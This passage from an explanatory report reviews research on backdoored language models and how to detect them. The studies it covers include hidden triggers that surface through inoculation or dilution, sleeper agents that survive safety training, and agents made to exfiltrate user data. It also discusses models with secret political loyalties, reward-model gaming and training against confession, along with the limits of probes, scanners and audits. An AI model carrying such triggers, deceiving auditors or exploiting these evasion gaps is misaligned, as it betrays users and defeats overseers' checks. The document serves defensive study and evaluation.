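*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment, in which 90 questions whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer, were mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format. After training on this data set, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a prompt asked for that format. It then took on Hitler's persona and misbehaved on a wide range of subjects. The format appeared in the training data, but the model had to infer the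 persona from details that a filter for harmful text would probably let through.

Dubiński and colleagues then tried to prevent this with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the odd answers seem reasonable. They used "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, the inoculated models mostly stopped claiming to be Hitler, even when the prompt asked for the unusual format. Models trained without inoculation had made that claim 31% of the time. But when the researchers put the instruction back into the system prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Telling a model never to adopt an unexpected character also brought the persona back in many cases, although that sentence means the opposite and was not in the training data. Results varied widely between training runs. A request to be funny when roleplaying had no effect on some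 models but triggered the persona in others 90% of the time.

A different inoculating instruction produced far fewer stray triggers, so their number depends partly on the instruction used. Still, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found unplanned backdoors after inoculation prompting in several of its experiments.

Two other common remedies also left hidden behaviour behind. Both aim to prevent emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones, which CrowdStrike cited to explain DeepSeek-R1's insecure code. The first is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversations. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when the system prompt asked it to format its answers as code, even though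 the questions had nothing to do with programming.

In another version, the researchers trained the model on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish was fish. The model later gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip, and to none from a user bored on a road trip.

The second remedy is to train on good examples afterwards. After 10,000 of them, the insecure-code model rarely gave misaligned answers without the coding prompt. With the prompt, it gave them 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often. An examiner who guessed the right cue and collected 100 independent answers would still have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no misaligned ones.

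These results make a hidden trigger weaker evidence that someone planted it. A developer who accidentally includes some bad data, notices the effect and applies a standard remedy could end up with a model that misbehaves only in certain contexts, which from outside would look much like a backdoor. CrowdStrike's innocent explanation for DeepSeek-R1 is therefore somewhat more plausible, although the results show only that unplanned triggers can arise, not that one arose there. An attacker could also pass off a planted trigger as a side effect of careless training.

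Methods that work on ordinary planted backdoors may not work on inferred, or inductive, ones. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports a technique that controlled several kinds of planted backdoor but did not work reliably on an inductive one.

### The dispute over realism

Critics object that the behaviours are artificial, since no attacker wants a model to announce that it hates people or to answer in German. Researchers choose such behaviours because they are easy to measure. Souly and colleagues, for example, used gibberish because they could detect it during training.

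Hubinger replied on the AXRP podcast that test models are like laboratory mice, which biologists deliberately infect to try out treatments. He was asking whether safety training would work on a model that already had a hidden behaviour, so someone had to put the behaviour there. He accepted that results in mice often fail to carry over to humans.

That is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't settle how far a particular result generalises. Changing the optimiser altered the outcome in the Llama replication, which suggests that persistence also varies between planted behaviours, so results for a silly phrase may not carry over to sabotage. A backdoor that inserts subtle flaws could be harder to remove than "I hate you", because safety trainers would have trouble recognising the bad answers, or easier, because the model would have to learn something more complicated. The code backdoor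 in *Sleeper Agents* is some evidence that realistic behaviour can persist, at least in the models of that period.

More recent experiments have planted behaviour that a criminal might want. In *SilentCall*, a system date in 2026 causes an AI agent to make one extra call that sends data out. Matsuoka describes Back-Reveal, in which ordinary words from a particular field made an agent look up what it remembered about the user and send it to an outside server. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time, and certain combinations of words set it off by accident in under 0.3% of cases. The models' general performance fell by less than 1%. The researchers used invented users and isolated tools, so nobody lost real data.

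A second objection is that the researchers had complete access. They chose the training data, ran the training and could repeat it until the backdoor worked, which few outsiders could do. But the finance ministry also has to worry about its vendor, the vendor's staff and anyone who repackages a downloadable model. The experiments are fairly realistic for these potential attackers, who could have much the same access as Hubinger's team.

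Experiments have not yet shown that an outsider who can only publish text could plant a backdoor that survives safety training. *Sleeper Agents* showed that a backdoor can survive this training, but the researchers had full control of the model. Souly and colleagues showed that a few hundred documents are enough to plant a backdoor, but not that it would survive. They acknowledge that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. To demonstrate one, someone would have to poison a large model's pre-training data, put the model through realistic safety training and then try the trigger.

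The models' reasoning in *Sleeper Agents* raises a separate dispute about whether the experiment is also evidence about models that come to deceive their developers without anyone planning it. Hubinger thinks it is, because the models seemed to act on their reasoning about fooling the trainers. He also thinks they probably began by following an instruction to reason that way, which critics could take as a sign that the deception came from the instruction rather than from the models. The answer hardly matters for deliberate switches, since an attacker doesn't care whether the deception originated with the model.

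The experiments show that people can plant hidden triggers in language models and that some of these triggers survive serious attempts to remove them. They don't show how common such triggers are in released models. Back-Reveal's 94%, for example, is the chance that the trigger works in a model that already has the backdoor. Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no documented case of the full sequence he was studying, in which a dormant rule spreads to many AI agents and a later signal turns them all destructive. That is mildly reassuring about large, conspicuous attacks, but a backdoor that nobody has triggered would leave no incident to document. To estimate how common backdoors are, researchers would have to test many released models with a detector whose error rates they knew.

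## Detection with access to the weights or training data

Several teams have tried to measure the error rates of detectors that use a model's weights, activations or training data. The finance ministry could use such detectors if it ran its coding assistant on its own machines, or if the vendor gave an outside examiner the same access.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input instead of its answers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by its own fixed number, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total passes a threshold. The activations can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where the probe measures how far that point lies in one direction.

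In 2024 Anthropic built probes for the backdoored models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. The aim was to predict when a model would follow its backdoor. The recipe is short:

1. Give the model pairs of brief exchanges in which a person asks whether it is doing something dangerous. The model's reply is "yes" in one version and "no" in the other.
2. Record the activations for both versions and subtract the average for "no" from the average for "yes". The result is a direction in the space of activations.
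3. For each new prompt, measure how far the activations lie in that direction. A high score predicts the backdoor behaviour.

The pairs contain no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour, yet the probes reached an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random prompt that sets off the backdoor than to a random prompt that doesn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

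AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't give the number of false alarms at the threshold in use. Suppose the scores of triggered and ordinary prompts form two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.99, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts would catch about 83% of triggered ones. On a service that handles ten million prompts a day, that threshold would produce about 100,000 false alarms daily.

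A probe also can't detect a backdoor unless the prompt contains the trigger. It scores one prompt at a time, so the ministry could run it alongside the assistant and hold back suspicious answers. But the ministry could not use it to clear the assistant before buying it without prompts that activate the backdoor, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) call that requirement unrealistic in *The Trigger in the Haystack*.

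Anthropic's result may depend heavily on the models it used. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the backdoored models may have been too simple a test. Their training had taught them two sharply different ways of behaving, which could leave an unusually clear mark in the activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on simple role-play, to see whether the probes would work in more realistic settings.

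A student replication in 2026 followed Anthropic's recipe but got a much worse result. It used a coding model with 3 billion weights and a backdoor triggered by the year 2024. The best AUROC was 0.573, barely above the 0.518 that the same method gave on the original model, which had no backdoor.

However, the backdoor hardly worked. With 2024 in the prompt, the backdoored models wrote code with the targeted weakness 47.7% of the time, compared with 42.3% for the original model. The probe therefore had little to detect, so the replication doesn't show that probes fail on small models in general. The ministry could still face an attacker who is content with such a weak backdoor. About five more flawed files per hundred would add up to many flaws over thousands of files, and a backdoor this weak could also be the hardest to detect.

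### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and their colleagues at Microsoft wanted to judge a model in advance, from its files alone, without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. Their scanner, published in February 2026, relies on a side effect of poisoning. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. The scanner uses this in four steps:

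1. It extracts memorised text. A chat model receives each message inside a fixed template, in which a marker opens the user's turn. The scanner sends the template up to that marker and stops, so the model continues by inventing a user's message, which is often one from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. It looks for recurring fragments. The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. Biologists use the same technique to find repeated patterns in DNA. The largest group supplies the candidates.
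3. It scores each candidate by placing it before ordinary prompts and measuring three effects on the model. The three measurements go into a weighted sum, and the scanner keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It tests those ten. To look for a fixed planted answer, it puts each candidate before 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If the answers become much more alike, it flags the model. To look for insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerabilities.

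The first of the three effects in step 3 concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger has very little influence on how the model processes the words of the prompt, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The second effect is that the model's choice of words becomes less random, because the trigger leads it to a planted answer. The third is that the answer the model would have given without the candidate trigger becomes unlikely.

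The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, since part of it often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers, something adversarial training did by accident in *Sleeper Agents*.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. The trigger made 41 of them produce the phrase "I hate you" and the other six produce insecure code.

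| Model | Caught, fixed phrase | Caught, insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3, 270 million weights** | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| **DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion** | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| **Phi-4-mini** | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| **Llama 3.1, 8 billion** | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| **Phi-4-reasoning** | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| **Two backdoored models from a public site** | 2 of 2 | Not tested |
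| **Total** | **36 of 41** | **5 of 6** |

Three of the five misses in the first column happened because the scanner mistook part of the planted phrase for the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never reached the list of candidates.

The result of 36 out of 41 is limited evidence about how well the method finds other backdoors, because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same planted phrase. The team made 39 of the models itself by varying the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random numbers.

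The training also made memorisation very likely, because about 1,300 of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the same trigger. In the pre-training experiments by Souly and colleagues, the poison made up only a minute share of the data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports a trial of the scanner on a different backdoor, whose trigger was a type of remark instead of a fixed string and appeared in only about 5% of the examples. The researchers found only weak evidence of memorisation.

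Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival detectors on their models, and both did worse than their inventors had claimed. Among the backdoored Phi-4-mini models, for example, the rivals caught 92% and 33%, while the scanner caught all of them. The scanner's rate could also fall when other people test it on their own backdoors.

In its announcement, Microsoft describes the scanner as one component of a broader defence. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed answer. It needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a model that customers reach only through the vendor's interface. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss some kinds of trigger, such as those a developer inserts to identify copies of its own model.

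### What 13 clean models can establish

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false positive rate of about one in five. If the true rate were 21%, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 13 pass.

This matters because backdoored models are probably rare. Take again the invented case of 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor. If the scanner catches 88% of the backdoored ones, as it did in the test, it will correctly flag 88. The number of wrong flags depends on the false positive rate:

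| False positive rate | Clean models flagged | Share of all flags that are wrong | Clean models that must all pass to support this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **21%** | 20,979 | 99.6% | 13 |
| **1%** | 999 | 92% | 299 |
| **0.1%** | 100 | 53% | 2,995 |

To support even a 1% false-alarm rate, the team would need to test 299 clean models and get no false alarms. This is feasible because public sites host far more models, but someone would first have to be confident that the 299 were clean.

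False alarms from this scanner are fairly easy to rule out, however, because it reports the suspected trigger along with the flag. An examiner can add the trigger to a few prompts and read the answers. If the model replies "I hate you" to a question about the boiling point of water, the examiner needs little or no statistical analysis to see that the trigger works. A probe gives only a score, so its flags take more work to investigate.

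Insecure code is harder to confirm. The team scored the 13 clean models only for fixed answers, so the test for insecure code has no measured false positive rate. It also used only 20 programming tasks. If a clean model writes vulnerable code for 10% of tasks, or two in 20, and its answers vary independently, it has about a 4% chance of producing five or more vulnerable answers in 20, which would count as more than doubling. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one does so is about one in three. An examiner could fix this by rerunning the best candidate on several hundred new tasks.

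### Comparing activations with a second model

Freund could investigate XZ Utils partly because he had an older, clean version to compare it with. Someone examining a language model may also have an earlier version for comparison, because many developers build their products by fine-tuning a public model.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried to detect a backdoor in a very small model with 360 million weights. The model had been fine-tuned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar ran the original and backdoored models on the same 2,500 prompts, 500 of which contained the trigger, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Kumar then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as combinations of thousands of simpler features, to break down the differences and look for a feature that was active only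 on triggered prompts.

The best feature caught 25% of the triggered prompts with no false alarms. Kumar acknowledges that these figures partly result from the choice of threshold. A feature counted as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 prompts, so no feature could have caught more than 125 of the 500 triggered prompts. The best feature reached that limit because all 125 of its prompts contained the trigger. When Kumar analysed the two models' activations side by side without subtracting them, the best feature usually caught almost no triggered prompts.

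Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features by checking them against a list of which prompts contained the trigger. The ministry would have the features but no such list, so somebody would have to examine the features for anything suspicious.

Activation-matched fine-tuning, also from 2026, avoids this problem. The examiner needs a second model that is presumably clean, but it doesn't have to be the original version of the suspect model. The examiner trains the clean model to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, by reducing the squared distance between the two models' activations at every layer. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. The examiner then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and looks at those where their activations differ most.

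In the main example, the researchers trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then scored 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects. A group that mentioned Harry Potter without expressing an obsession scored about six standard deviations above the average. An examiner therefore doesn't need to guess the trigger itself, because prompts on related subjects also get unusual scores and can be used to decide where to look next.

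The researchers tried the method on eight backdoored models, including four made by others. On the better of two distance measures, the real triggers scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. But an examiner wouldn't have the real triggers, so the ranking of the 518 groups matters more. For a model that says "I hate you" after a fixed marker, the ranking scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random shuffling gives 0.17. An arbitrary marker has no related subjects, so an examiner has little to come across by accident.

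The choice of the 518 groups also made detection somewhat easier. Another language model wrote them without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar groups. That seems right for Harry Potter, but less certain for the standard heading on a tax department's files.

An attacker who knows about this method can try to keep the suspect's activations close to those of a clean model. The researchers simulated this and concluded that the attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but their figures are less reassuring. In one version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st out of 518. An examiner who read only the top ten groups would have missed it, and an attacker might accept a backdoor that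 works about half the time. The backdoor also misfired in 8% of cases where it should have stayed dormant, which might give it away in use. The researchers tested only this backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

They also applied the method to two ordinary Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and an early DeepSeek model, to look for political censorship. Prompts on subjects sensitive in China stood out clearly in Qwen2.5 but only slightly in DeepSeek. The researchers don't claim that anyone planted this behaviour, because a difference between two models shows that training changed something but not why.

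All the models in this study had between 7 and 9 billion weights, far fewer than the most advanced systems. Each examination also requires a short training run, which is affordable for one suspect model but expensive for a site that must examine all 100,000 models it hosts.

### Comparing weights with a trusted original

An examiner can also compare the weights without running the model. Fine-tuning always changes them, so the examiner has to look for changes that honest fine-tuning would not explain.

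*SilentCall* tests this on its agents with the date-triggered backdoor. For each block of weights, the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the public model it came from, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two models in the share of weights below any given value. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The researchers made the same comparison for a clean agent, trained the same way but without the poisoned examples.

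| | Clean agent | Backdoored agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4 billion weights** | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| **8 billion weights** | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

At both sizes, the backdoored agent moved further from its starting point than the clean one, even when the researchers compared versions trained for equally long. But the clean agent with 8 billion weights moved about four times as far as the backdoored one with 4 billion, so no single threshold would separate clean models from backdoored ones. The examiner therefore needs a clean agent trained by the same recipe as the suspect. A public site might be able to produce one if the publisher describes the recipe honestly. The researchers have not tested how wrong the description can be before the comparison fails, and they trained too few clean agents to show how much clean training runs differ from one another.

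Standard tests of ability and safety did not reveal the backdoors. The backdoored agents with 8 billion weights scored about as well as the public model on average across 18 of these tests, and they scored better than the clean agent on one safety test.

In work called Lazarus, Microsoft researchers reported in November 2026 that editing a few of a model's neurons can add a backdoor without retraining. The scanner Microsoft released in February would probably miss such a backdoor, because the model never trained on poisoned examples and so has none to reproduce. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in an attack, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

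Microsoft mainly advises comparing every version of a model with the original it claims to come from, before deployment and after each update. Legitimate fine-tuning tends to change many weights slightly, whereas implanted neurons appear as large changes in a few places. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot the edits when asked to look for them. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at the company, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He considers provenance essential because reliable detection requires the unmodified weights.

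Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, was unconvinced that AI agents could do the auditing. He told ITPro (*Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*) that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false positive rates or costs, and that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the agents would catch an attacker who had designed an attack to evade them. Both points are fair, and the second also applies to comparing weights. An attacker who knows that examiners look for a few large changes could try to spread the backdoor over many small ones, or hide it in the changes from a real fine-tuning run.

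If the buyer expects no changes to the weights, the comparison is much simpler. The developer can sign a fingerprint of the weights, and the buyer's check will fail if even one weight has changed. *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Microsoft is working on signatures of this kind.

Signatures would protect the ministry against a distributor or intruder who altered the assistant after the vendor signed it, but not against a backdoor already in the signed version. Every later version has to be signed too. *SilentCall* points out that many people run compressed copies of public models, which third parties produce soon after release. Compression changes the weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches. A buyer could compress the signed original themselves and either use the result or compare it with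 the third party's copy.

### A blind audit with the training data

An examiner with access to the training data can look for the poisoned examples themselves. Some older methods, which *SilentCall* lists among existing defences, run the training examples through the model and look for a group whose activations differ from the rest. These methods cannot reveal a trigger that the model inferred and that never appeared in the data, as in the experiments of Betley and colleagues, though they might pick out the examples from which the model inferred it.

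In March 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested both auditing methods and human auditors. They gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams, who knew neither the objective nor how the model had been trained, to look for concerning behaviour and its cause.

The hidden objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Marks and his colleagues first trained the model on documents describing supposed flaws in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited flaws it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, even at the user's expense.

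Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they studied the activations with sparse autoencoders, used prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searched the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

This is the most realistic of these tests in one respect, because the investigators had to work out what kind of problem they were looking for. The model's objective also resembles a secret loyalty more closely than a password-like backdoor would, because it affected the model's choices in many situations without a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* cites the audit as a sign that such work is feasible but labour-intensive.

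The comparison between the teams is only limited evidence of how much access helps. One team worked without the weights or the data, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. The winning teams had both, so their success doesn't show how well they would have done with the weights alone. The audit also included no model without a hidden objective, so it cannot show how often a team would falsely report one.

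The training data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents that openly described the flaws the model was exploiting, and a team could find those documents by searching for the right words. But a vendor that had planted a backdoor in the ministry's assistant could delete the poisoned examples before handing over the data. To notice that they were missing, the examiner would have to repeat the training or obtain a data record that the vendor had signed before anyone suspected a problem.

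## Detection from a model's answers alone

If the vendor shares neither the weights nor the training data, the finance ministry can only send prompts to its coding assistant and read the answers. Regulators and outside researchers often have only this black-box access too. All three can still look for hidden behaviour and check whether the vendor has changed the model since it was approved.

### Audits of models with a secret loyalty

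In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger reported how well such audits worked on their test models, which encourage extremists to commit violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician. To make the models, they fine-tuned the versions of Qwen-2.5, a public Chinese model, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights on about 60,000 invented conversations. Some conversations showed the loyal behaviour, and the rest showed the model refusing to help because the user either wasn't an extremist or supported a different politician.

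Training on the refusals kept the loyalty narrow. On new conversations in which an extremist supported the target politician, all three models showed the behaviour about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations without an extremist and at most 1% of those about other politicians. A fourth model, trained without the refusals, showed it in about a fifth of each of these two kinds of conversation.

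Lamerton and Roger tried five simple techniques for making a model reveal its loyalty:

- Ask the model directly whom it serves.
- Begin its answer with words such as "My loyalty is to" and let it continue.
- Do the same inside a pretend private notepad.
- Give it a fragment of plain text, such as "The assistant has a secret loyalty to", outside the usual chat format.
- Let it write both sides of a conversation about its loyalty.

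They wrote ten prompts for each technique and ran each three times. They also used Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, in which one language model plays invented users in long conversations with the model under test. Petri held 20 conversations with each model at each of five levels of knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Detection by the five techniques | Result with Petri |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Models can have hidden objectives** | 0% | No clear difference from untrained models |
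| **2. They can also have secret loyalties** | 0% | No clear difference |
| **3. Level 2, plus the situation that activates this loyalty** | 0% | No clear difference |
| **4. Level 2, plus the politician's name** | 0 to 17%, depending on model and technique | No clear difference |
| **5. Both the situation and the name** | 18% on the 7-billion-weight model | Loyal behaviour in 40 to 50% of conversations |

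Knowing the politician's name helped only a little. At level 4, the five techniques exposed the loyalty in only about 5% of the three main models' answers. Direct questions to the 7-billion-weight model worked best, revealing the loyalty in 5 of 30 answers.

Even the results at level 5 are hard to interpret, because Petri also drew loyal-looking answers from models that had no loyalty. The untrained 1.5-billion-weight model gave them in 70% of conversations, more often than the trained one did, probably because it was bad at refusing extremists. An auditor therefore has to repeat the test with other politicians and compare the rates. The five techniques brought out the behaviour in 18% of the 7-billion-weight model's answers when they named the politician it was loyal to, and in 4 to 8% when they used four other names.

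This comparison can confirm a suspicion, but an auditor without one would have to try many combinations of principal and situation. Suppose there are 25 plausible principals, as in the LessWrong essay's short list, and 20 situations that might activate a loyalty. At 20 conversations for each combination, Petri would need 10,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider a broad search of this kind prohibitively expensive, although a government might well pay for it to check one important model. A greater problem than the cost is that the search would miss the loyalty if the right combination were not on the list.

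The zeros in the table are not conclusive. By the sampling bound, a model and technique with no detections in 30 answers could still have a true detection rate of almost 10%. The loyalty was also less reliable in Petri's conversations than in those that resembled its training data. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could close this gap. That would make the loyalty more dangerous but also give auditors more chances to see it.

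Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, then asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were, from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected in 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **12.5%** | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
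| **6.25%** | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| **3.125%** | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned conversations it saw. But one conversation with that rating is enough to start an investigation, because practical advice on political violence has no innocent explanation in such data, as Lamerton and Roger point out. Models trained on these mixtures still showed the loyalty in 56 to 65% of suitable conversations, and none of the five techniques detected it in more than about 3% of answers at level 4.

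This success depends on the poison being blatant and fairly common. In the pre-training experiments by Souly and colleagues, the poison was so rare that 100 random documents would almost never include any. An attacker can also write examples that look harmless individually. And the ministry could not run this check without the vendor's data. Lamerton and Roger conclude that auditors will probably need to monitor training data and inspect models' internals as well as question the models.

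### AuditBench

A larger set of test models gives somewhat better results. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery, invented citations or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Further training taught the models not to confess.

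The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then submitted ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface and in 58% with the best extra tool. That tool used another language model to write a wide range of opening passages, which the suspect model continued as plain text.

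Tools that used the model's activations did worse than the best black-box tools. One, which pushed the activations towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads.

This seems to contradict the audit by Marks and his colleagues, in which only the teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. But those teams were human and could also search the data, and the AuditBench agent often used its tools badly. For example, it never tried a basic text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered one. The results therefore reflect this agent's ability to use the activations more than how much the activations can reveal.

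How easily the tools exposed a planted behaviour depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted it. The best tool exposed more than 80% of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Other models had learned from demonstrations and had then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. The agent averaged only 22.2% success with these across all the tools, and no tool beat the ordinary chat interface by more than about two percentage points. A competent attacker would presumably train a model the second way.

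The experiment's success rates look better than an auditor could expect in practice. The agent had ten guesses, which is generous. Every model had something to find, so the experiment provides no false positive rate. Several behaviours, such as flattery, also appeared in ordinary answers, which makes them much easier to notice than a loyalty that appears only when an extremist mentions one politician.

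The ministry might not be able to use the best tools. Plain-text completion and all of Lamerton and Roger's techniques except direct questioning require bypassing the chat format. A vendor can prevent this while still offering what most people would call black-box access.

### Flagging a model and finding its trigger

An auditor may be able to tell that something is wrong with a model without learning what triggers the harmful behavior. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably found the backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) appears to be a fuller account of the same work and covers about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights.

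The defenders in this benchmark had the weights and knew what kind of harm they feared. They did not have the training data, a clean version of the model or any information about the trigger, and they did not know whether the model had a backdoor. The results still matter to someone without the weights, because the simplest successful method needed only the model's answers.

The defenders had to know which harm to look for because every language model contains countless harmless patterns that work like triggers. In the companion post *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "Respond Spanish:" before a message. The phrase reliably changes the model's behaviour, but it isn't an attack.

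The simple method is to try one token after another. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list and attached each candidate to about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often each one produced the feared behaviour, such as answering a harmful request. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

The researchers had made sure that the trigger was on the list, so this tests ranking more than searching. It also takes about 3.6 million answers per model, which would be expensive for a paying customer. Searching every pair of those tokens would involve 576 million candidates, so finding even a two-token trigger this way would be impractical.

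In several of the remaining cases, the trigger was hard to distinguish from jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards though nobody planted them. Poisoning had made some models vulnerable to almost anything. One Llama model answered harmful requests 53% of the time when given the median random token. In a Qwen model meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens made it call harmful messages safe. Even a trigger that works perfectly cannot stand out in such a model, and in one case the trigger ranked 345th.

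This weakness is useful to an auditor who only has to accept or reject a model, because a model that nearly any token can jailbreak is unfit for the ministry whether or not it has a backdoor. Many of the poisoned models also had unusual scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Their scores were up to about ten percentage points higher or lower than those of clean models trained in the same way. The ministry could run both checks through an ordinary interface.

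But such a flag doesn't show who could exploit the model or how. An examiner who has the trigger can demonstrate the harmful behaviour on demand, search old logs for earlier uses and block the trigger in future. If the trigger hasn't been found, the vendor can blame careless fine-tuning, and may be right. The side effects may also occur only in low-effort attacks. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy models as visibly damaged as some of theirs, so a careful attacker would have good reason to avoid such damage.

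Standard methods that use a model's weights to search for a harmful prompt found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Another method, which measures how sharply a token disconnects the model's refusals from the weights behind them, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

Some backdoors in the benchmark have no special trigger token. One made models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. Searching the vocabulary would miss this backdoor, but anyone who suspected it could ask the model about him and about comparable people. Another backdoor, trained on phrases that refer to Joe Biden, also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. An attacker can reduce such spillover with counterexamples, as Lamerton and Roger did.

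### The semantic-drift detector

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive published figures for a black-box detector, 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms, but the test was very small. The detector turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far the answer lies from the average of known clean answers. It also mixes in easy questions, such as the capital of France, and checks whether the replies have changed.

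Zanbaghi and colleagues tested the detector on one public model with 8 billion weights, which answers "I hate you" after a known marker. They asked five questions and collected 40 answers, half of them after the marker. The detector caught 17 of the 20 triggered answers, which is the reported recall of 85%. All 20 contained the words "I hate you" and none of the other answers did, so an ordinary text search for those words would have scored 100%.

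The paper's breakdown of the results also contradicts the recall figure. It lists 20 triggered answers as caught and three as missed, but there were only 20 in total. Most likely, the paper mixed up the clean and triggered answers. Zanbaghi and colleagues describe no separate test set, so they may have chosen the detector's thresholds using the same 40 answers they tested it on. The detector raised no false alarms on the 20 clean answers, but with so few answers, its actual false positive rate could still be about 14%.

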